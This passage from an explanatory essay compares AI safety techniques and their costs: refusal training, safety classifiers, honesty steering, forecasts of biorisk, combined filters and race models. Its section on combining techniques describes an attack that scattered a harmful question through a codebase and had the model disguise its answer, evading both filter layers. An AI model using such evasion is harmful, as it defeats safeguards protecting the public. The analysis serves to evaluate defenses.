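Some effects persisted. Chen and colleagues' best methods kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times larger. Canale fixed the rules for success in advance and repeated the tests for false answers and risky dispositions on five sizes of Qwen3, a newer model family. The exponents were −0.53 for false answers and 0.30 for risky dispositions. Both risks stayed in the same class, although the result for dispositions depended on the smallest model. Defending the Pythia classifiers also gave exponents below 1 on all four tasks, from 0.35 to 0.60, though Canale counts one of them as undetermined.

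Training against one risk sometimes reduced another. In Canale's experiments, training on truthfulness lowered the rate of risky dispositions by an average of 16 points, and training on dispositions lowered the rate of false answers by 14. Training against sycophancy barely changed either rate. All three tests used questions with two options, so learning the format may explain part of the shared gain.

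How randomly a model chose its words had little effect on how often agents refused harmful tasks. GPT-5 refused 78% of them with the most predictable setting and 76% with a more random one, and most other models changed as little. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which refused 78% with the predictable setting and 87% with the random one when given its tools.

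## Putting the results in one table and choosing from it

A technique's effect can change so much between models that a table of techniques has to show where each figure came from. The table below uses results from earlier sections. A dash means no measurement was available, not that the effect was zero.

| Group | Technique | Capability change | One-off cost | Running cost | False refusals | Residual-risk measure | Where tested | Date |
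|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Short refusals (DirectRefusal) | −30.9 points, three reasoning tests | 10 minutes on eight H200 chips | – | – | Harmful answers, 60.4% → 0.8% | s1.1-32B | March 2025 |
| A | SafeChain data | −7.1 points, same tests | 15 minutes on eight H200 chips | – | – | Harmful answers, 60.4% → 30.8% | s1.1-32B | March 2025 |
| B | Classifiers, previous generation | Model unchanged | – | About 24%, borrowed from the 2025 version | At most 730 per million queries | 0.019 serious failures per thousand red-team queries | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | January 2026 |
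| B | Classifiers, final system | Model unchanged | About 1,736 hours of red-teaming, other costs unpublished | About 1% | At most 500 per million queries | 0.005 serious failures per thousand red-team queries | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | January 2026 |
| C | Honesty steering, StTP | −16.4 points, MMLU | – | – | – | Honesty score, 24 → 77 out of 100 | Llama-3.3-70B | April 2026 |
| C | Honesty steering, StMP | −3.3 points, MMLU | – | – | – | Honesty score, 24 → 62 out of 100 | Llama-3.3-70B | April 2026 |

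Only rows in the same group may be ranked against each other. Groups A and C each cover one model and one set of tests. The ranking in group B is provisional because the two systems guarded different models and were tested on partly different questions.

The techniques can't be ranked across groups because their risk figures measure different things. The harmful score of 0.8% for short refusals, or 8 per thousand, is the rate of answers to plain harmful questions, while the final classifier system's 0.005 per thousand is the rate of successful attacks by people who spent hours refining them. Sorting the table by its risk column would therefore make the classifier system look, misleadingly, 1,600 times safer than short refusals. To compare the groups, someone would have to apply every technique to one model and run the same tests on each version.

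The one-off cost figures in group A are precise but nearly useless. *Safety Tax* favours DirectRefusal for efficiency because SafeChain's long reasoning made training take 1.47 times as long. On eight chips, training took 2.0 chip-hours instead of 1.3, or about $6 instead of $4 at an assumed $3 per chip-hour. That $2 difference is trivial beside a 24-point difference in reasoning accuracy. The figures also omit the larger expense, which is the labour of building and checking the data.

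Recalculating every difference before copying it into a table can reveal inconsistencies in a paper. The text of *Safety Tax* gives SafeChain's reduction in harmful answers as 29.1 points, but the scores in the paper's table give 29.6.

### Three kinds of range

A single number in a cell doesn't show how uncertain it is, and a range helps only if the reader knows what kind of range it is.

Sampling error shrinks as a test gets longer. DirectRefusal's harmful score of 0.8% (8 answers in 1,000) has a 95% interval of about 0.3% to 1.6%, and SafeChain's score of 30.8% has an interval of about 28% to 34%.

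Variation between models is a different quantity, and more questions don't reduce it. Across the three reasoning models in *Safety Tax*, DirectRefusal removed between 28 and 60 points of harm. SafeChain's effect ran from 30 points less harm to 1 point more. The right label for these is "lowest to highest of three models", because they are not confidence intervals. If the three models were a random sample of the models a developer might use, a fourth would fall outside their range half the time. In general, for n models, the chance is

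$$\frac{2}{n+1}$$

so it would take 39 models to bring it down to 5%. These three models all started from the same version of Qwen, so they probably vary less than a random sample would.

Refusal rates also vary with the data they are measured on. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of two of their classifier systems so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations. On production traffic, one refused 0.073% of queries and the other 0.038%.

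The third kind of range is expert judgement, which people use when there are too few events to count. It records what somebody believes, and its label should include who they are and when they were asked.

### Estimates from experts

The most useful expert estimates I found are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. It then asked how their estimates would change under various conditions.

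| Condition | Median expert's estimate for the year |
|---|---|
| None stated | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with two safeguards in place | 0.4% |

One safeguard was that AI companies keep the weights of their most advanced models private and defend those models against jailbreaks. The other was a legal requirement that companies selling synthetic DNA screen customers and orders.

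The study's charts show a 95% confidence interval around each median. The interval measures uncertainty about the median, so it narrows as more experts answer, even if they disagree just as much. A reader who mistakes it for the range of expert opinion will think the experts agreed far more than they did.

The forecasts also went out of date quickly. Most participants expected AI to match the top virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that the tournament forecasters predicted the results of a later laboratory trial more accurately than specialists in biosecurity or virology did. After seeing the results, most participants slightly lowered their estimates of epidemic risk, and their estimates moved closer together.

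Collecting such estimates takes a lot of work. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) asked nine cybersecurity experts for a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess for each quantity, which they revised in a second round. One model of ransomware attacks had ten uncertain quantities to estimate at five levels of AI capability, so each expert had to give 50 sets of estimates, and the process took weeks or months. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes ways to reduce the work, such as holding some quantities fixed and having language models simulate the experts. Simulated estimates would need a label to distinguish them from those of human experts.

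Judgement and test results can share a cell if someone combines them openly. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends Bayesian methods, which treat an expert's estimate as a starting belief and update it with data. Suppose an expert thinks a safeguard fails 1% of the time and holds this about as firmly as if she had seen 1 failure in 100 trials. The safeguard then passes 300 tests without a failure. The updated estimate is

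$$\frac{1 + 0}{100 + 300} = 0.25\%$$

If she had been as sure as someone who had seen 10 failures in 1,000 trials, the result would be 10/1,300, or 0.77%. The table should therefore give the starting belief and its weight as well as the final figure.

### Auditing a published range

Suppose a published summary gives safety training a "capability cost of 5–15%". To use that range, a reader needs to know which studies, models and strength settings it covers, and what it is a percentage of. The six GPQA results in *Safety Tax* show how much the figure can change with these details.

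| Model | Safety data | Loss in points | Loss as a share of the original score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | SafeChain | 1.0 | 2% |
| s1.1-32B | SafeChain | 7.1 | 12% |
| LIMO32B | SafeChain | 8.1 | 16% |
| LIMO32B | DirectRefusal | 14.6 | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | DirectRefusal | 15.2 | 27% |
| s1.1-32B | DirectRefusal | 23.2 | 40% |

Three of the six losses are between 5 and 15 points, but only one is between 5% and 15% of the original score. Readers can't check the summary even against its own sources unless it states the unit.

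All six results also come from one training length, so they don't show the full range for either dataset. Averaging them wouldn't help much either, because the gap between the two datasets is larger than most of the gaps between models.

How the tax is defined can also shift a range. If four models' scores change by −4, −1, +2 and +3 points, the average change is zero, but the average tax is 1.25 points if gains count as zero, as they do in *SAVeR²*.

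A good audit also checks for conflicting results. In *Safety Tax*, the dataset with short reasoning did far more damage, but Xie and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Zhang and others that safety training with shorter reasoning gives a better trade-off. DirectRefusal may have done poorly because it is repetitive, not because its reasoning is short. A summary based on only one of these studies could get the direction of the effect wrong.

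If the sources behind "5–15%" can't be traced, the range is somebody's judgement, and the table should either label it as that or leave it out. A better entry for the six results above would be "1 to 23 points on GPQA, two datasets, three related models, one training length".

### The best of many

Even a well-labelled figure is likely to be too high if somebody chose it for being the best. If 150 methods are equally good and each test score has some random error, the highest score will exceed the true value by about 2.6 standard errors on average. The excess is about 1.5 standard errors with 10 methods and about 3.2 with 1,000.

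If the true accuracy is 70%, one standard error on a 200-question test is 3.2 points. The best of the 150 would therefore score about 78% by chance, and its lead would disappear on a new set of questions.

Real methods differ in quality, which reduces the bias. If σ_t is the spread of the methods' true scores and σ_e is the standard error of the test, the winner's expected excess is

$$2.6 \times \frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_t^2 + \sigma_e^2}}$$

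on the assumption that both follow a normal distribution. When the true differences are twice as large as the error, the excess falls to about 1.2 standard errors, or just under 4 points on this test. It falls further if every method answers the same questions, because some of the luck is then common to all of them.

The remedy is to run a new test on the technique that scored best, like the audits Chen and colleagues ran after scoring about 150 attempts for each failure.

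A milder version of the problem affects one of the classifier results. When Cunningham and colleagues combined pairs of classifiers, they picked the weights that minimised attack success on the same data they used to report it. This makes every combination look better than it should relative to the single classifiers. The bias is probably small, since they tuned only one number per pair and equal weights did nearly as well for the best pair.

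### When a total score reverses the ranking

With honest figures in the cells, it is tempting to add them up. The usual method multiplies each score by a weight and sums the results:

$$\text{total} = w \times \text{reasoning} + (1-w) \times \text{safety}$$

For the s1.1-32B model, let reasoning be the average accuracy on the three tests and safety be 100 minus the harmful score.

| Weight on reasoning | DirectRefusal | SafeChain | No safety training |
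|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | **65.8** | 62.8 | 51.5 |
| 60% | 59.2 | **61.5** | 53.9 |
| 90% | 39.2 | 57.6 | **61.0** |

Each of the three options wins at one of these weights, even though the measurements are the same in every row. DirectRefusal scores best when reasoning has less than 56% of the weight, SafeChain scores best from 56% to 81%, and doing nothing scores best above 81%. Someone who publishes only the 50% row has therefore chosen the winner by choosing the weight, perhaps without noticing.

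In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) found the same instability among finished models. They scored models on nine measures, including privacy, resistance to jailbreaks and false refusals, then ranked the top 15 under six sets of weights meant for different uses. Four models came first under at least one set. GPT-4o was first for research and 14th for coding assistance. Switching from one set of weights to another reversed the order of 27% of model pairs on average.

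They also tried 10,000 random sets of weights. Eight models came first at least once, but 82% of the time the winner was one of the four that led under equal weights. Total scores therefore seem good enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but not to put the strong ones in order. (Exact model names matter here as well. The "GPT-5" and "Claude-4.5" in the rankings are the smaller GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.)

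In a weighted total, as in an arithmetic mean, a high score can also offset an unacceptable one. A developer who can't release a model that answers 30% of harmful questions should remove SafeChain before calculating any totals. It is then safer to show the columns separately and give the weights at which the choice changes, such as the 56% and 81% above.

### Combining techniques

Developers often use several techniques at once, and the table's rows don't show what a combination would do. Take two filters that each miss 10% of attacks, where either one can block a request. An attack succeeds only if both miss it:

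$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(A \text{ misses}) \times P(B \text{ misses} \mid A \text{ misses})$$

If filters A and B each miss 10% of attacks, together they could miss anywhere from 0% to 10%. If their failures are independent, B misses 10% of the attacks that A misses, so the pair misses 1%. If B misses exactly the attacks that A misses, the pair misses 10% and B adds nothing. If they never miss the same attack, the pair misses none.

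If two filters each miss 10% of attacks and their failures have a correlation of ρ, the joint miss rate is 1% + 9% × ρ. Even a modest correlation of 0.3 gives 3.7%, nearly four times the 1% expected if the failures were independent. Sending the same attacks to both filters measures the joint miss rate directly. If each misses 100 out of 1,000 attacks and 40 of those get past both, the joint miss rate is 4%.

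The first Constitutional Classifiers show how one attack can defeat two layers. Sharma and colleagues designed their input filter partly to catch attempts to get around the output filter, but Cunningham and colleagues later found attacks that got past both. The attacker scattered pieces of a harmful question through a harmless-looking codebase, so the input filter didn't flag it, and then had Claude disguise its answer. Attackers look for cases where both layers fail, so an average over a fixed set of attacks is too optimistic.

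Layers that work in different ways tend to overlap less, as with the probe and the classifier in the final system. On stored attacks, combining a probe with a classifier lowered attack success much more than combining two classifiers, even though all of them were trained on similar data.

If a system blocks a request only when both filters flag it, false refusals fall, but the joint miss rate rises to 19% if the filters fail independently. A two-stage screen works this way, so Cunningham and colleagues set their first-stage threshold low enough to send the vast majority of known attacks to the second stage.

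Where nobody can test the layers together, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* lists tools that can at least make the dependence between them explicit. One is a Bayesian network, which maps which events influence which others and gives each a probability that depends on its causes. Experts can also judge a combination as a whole. The Forecasting Research Institute's 0.4% estimate covers both safeguards together, so it already includes whatever overlap the experts expected.

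### Comparing harm avoided with cost

Suppose a large developer is deciding whether to run classifiers against biological misuse and, if so, which of the two generations in the table to use. The example below uses the institute's median estimates for the benefit, and all the business figures are invented.

The two safeguards lower the annual chance of an epidemic from 1.25% to 0.4%, a reduction of 0.85 percentage points. If an epidemic kills 100,000 people, the study's minimum, that is 850 expected deaths avoided each year. Assume that half of the reduction comes from AI companies' safeguards, that this developer accounts for a fifth of that half, and that avoiding a death is worth $5 million:

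$$850 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{5} \times \$5\text{ million} = \$425\text{ million a year}$$

To compare costs, we assume that the developer spends $10 billion a year running its models, handles 100 billion requests, and counts each false refusal as a $1 loss. We also assume that both systems protect equally well.

| Annual figures, $ million | Previous generation | Final system |
|---|---|---|
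| Extra computation | 2,370 | 100 |
| False refusals | 73 | 50 |
| Staff and red-teaming | 20 | 20 |
| Total cost | 2,463 | 170 |
| Harm avoided | 425 | 425 |

The final system is worth running, and would remain so as long as the true benefit was at least 40% of the estimate. The previous system isn't worth running, because it would need a benefit nearly six times as large.

The 40% is less reassuring than it looks. The 1.25% applies only if AI already lets half of non-experts make influenza virus, and otherwise the benefit would be much smaller. The difference between two medians may also not match the reduction a typical expert expects. And the study's summary doesn't divide the benefit between the two safeguards, so splitting it in half is a guess. The estimate could also be wrong in the other direction, because an epidemic could kill far more than 100,000 people.

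More money should go into studying what the safeguard prevents than into refining the estimate of its running cost. If the running cost is 0.8% instead of 1%, the developer saves $20 million. If AI companies' safeguards provide a tenth of the reduction instead of half, the benefit falls by $340 million, to $85 million, and the decision reverses.

### Spending more only where the risk is

A developer doesn't have to apply a costly technique to everything. If tasks that account for a share *f* of total cost become *m* times as expensive, the total rises by

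$$f \times (m - 1)$$

Tripling the cost of 1% of tasks raises the total cost by 2%. *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* gives a more extreme example, in which making 0.1% of actions a hundred times as expensive adds only about 10%. Safety methods that seem far too expensive for general use could therefore still be worth developing. The extra spending might pay for more checking while the model works, or for a separate model that its developer has vetted more heavily.

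The share of risky tasks has to be measured by the computation they use, because they may be longer than average. If the riskiest 1% of tasks use 10% of the computation, tripling the computation for those tasks adds 20% to the total.

Picking out the right tasks is harder. Suppose that 1,000 tasks in a million are dangerous, and that a selector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It sends 900 dangerous tasks and 9,990 harmless ones for the expensive treatment. If all tasks cost about the same, tripling the cost of those 10,890 adds 2.2% to the total, most of it spent on harmless tasks. The other 100 dangerous tasks get no extra protection, however good the treatment is, so past a certain point improving the selector does more good than improving the treatment.

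The selector, like a classifier's first-stage screen, must use little compute and be hard to evade. Someone who splits a dangerous job into harmless-looking pieces, for example by scattering a question through a codebase, may never trigger it.

According to the essay, some tasks are easy to select because they are obviously critical, such as developing an advanced AI model or moving a large company's database. A developer can also make selection easier by arranging the work so that the critical steps happen in few places, as companies do when they give only a few trusted employees direct access to a bank account. One commenter asked how the "top" tasks were meant to be ranked, since companies already run classifiers on every prompt. The author replied that the ranking was by importance, meaning how much damage a mistake could do, while those classifiers mostly look for hazardous requests.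 The author concedes that the approach fails if risk is spread thinly over many ordinary tasks.

### A tax that changes with capability

Every figure so far applies to one level of AI capability. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt has proposed treating the required tax as a function of that level.

Some problems only need to be solved once. For example, engineers can keep using error-correcting codes to deal with noisy signals with very little effort. Others, such as computer security, need continuing work because each advance in the underlying systems gives attackers new vulnerabilities to exploit. Many problems need a large effort at first and a smaller, permanent one afterwards.

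The difference shows in the ratio of safety work to capability work. Suppose total capability work grows from 100 to 1,000 to 10,000 units, and keeping the risk acceptable requires a total of 10, then 300, then 500 units of safety work. The total safety work required never falls, but the required ratio goes from 10% to 30% and then to 5%. A developer who keeps the ratio at 10% would keep the risk acceptable at the first and last levels but not at the middle one.

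On this view, the peak of the curve matters more than today's value. Cotton-Barratt expects the peak for AI to come when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent, though this is a judgement rather than a measurement. Each level of acceptable risk has its own curve, and the curves may lie far apart when people don't know how hard the problem is. The power laws that Canale fitted to small models can't show a peak, because a single power law either always rises or always falls.

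### When developers compete

In the worked case, the developer would pay $170 million, but nearly all the benefit would go to other people. Competition makes that harder to accept. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, built a model of the problem, in which each developer buys computation and divides it between performance and safety:

$$p = B X_p^{\beta} \qquad s = A X_s^{\alpha} p^{-\theta}$$

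X_p and X_s are the amounts spent on performance and safety, and α and β set how fast each improves with computation. A and B are constants. θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises, so a high θ means a large safety tax. Each developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. In the basic version, each developer avoids causing a disaster with probability s/(1 + s), and the world is safe only if they all do. The winner gets a prize unless there is a disaster, in which case everyone incurs a penalty.

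If one of two equal rivals with β = 0.5 moves 19% of its performance computation to safety, its performance falls by 10% and its chance of winning falls from 50% to 47.4%. The other rival also benefits from the lower risk of disaster, without giving up anything.

Jensen and colleagues found the developers' best strategies by computer, since the equations have no simple solution. When the developers are identical, more expensive computation makes the world safer only if θ is greater than α/β. The reason is that multiplying all spending by *c* multiplies *s* by

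$$c^{\,\alpha - \theta\beta}$$

With α and β both at 0.5 and θ at 1.5, doubling all spending multiplies *s* by 0.84. A developer's chance of avoiding disaster would fall from 90% to about 88%. Anything that makes developers buy less computation, such as a higher price, then helps. If θ is below 1, the same price rise does harm.

Subsidies can also increase the risk of disaster. A small subsidy to one developer may do so by bringing rivals closer together or pushing the others to take risks to catch up. A large enough subsidy can make disaster extremely unlikely, because the developer can win easily and spend the rest of the subsidy on safety. Even subsidising the more cautious developer reliably helps only when its rivals are much less cautious.

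The model uses no data on real developers, and there is little evidence for its assumption that safety improves with computation by a power law. It also treats the race as a single decision, though the required tax may change during the race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in which two firms advance towards a safety threshold that keeps rising. In that model, the firms can race indefinitely when risk is low but not when it is high, and holding a steady pace is harder when they can hide their capabilities.

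In a plain-language summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen concludes that changing the price of computation isn't an especially promising way to improve safety. A discount for developers who pass a safety audit would probably work much better. Developers would then have a financial reason to pass, so the audit would need measurements that they can't improve just by training for the test or resubmitting until they pass.
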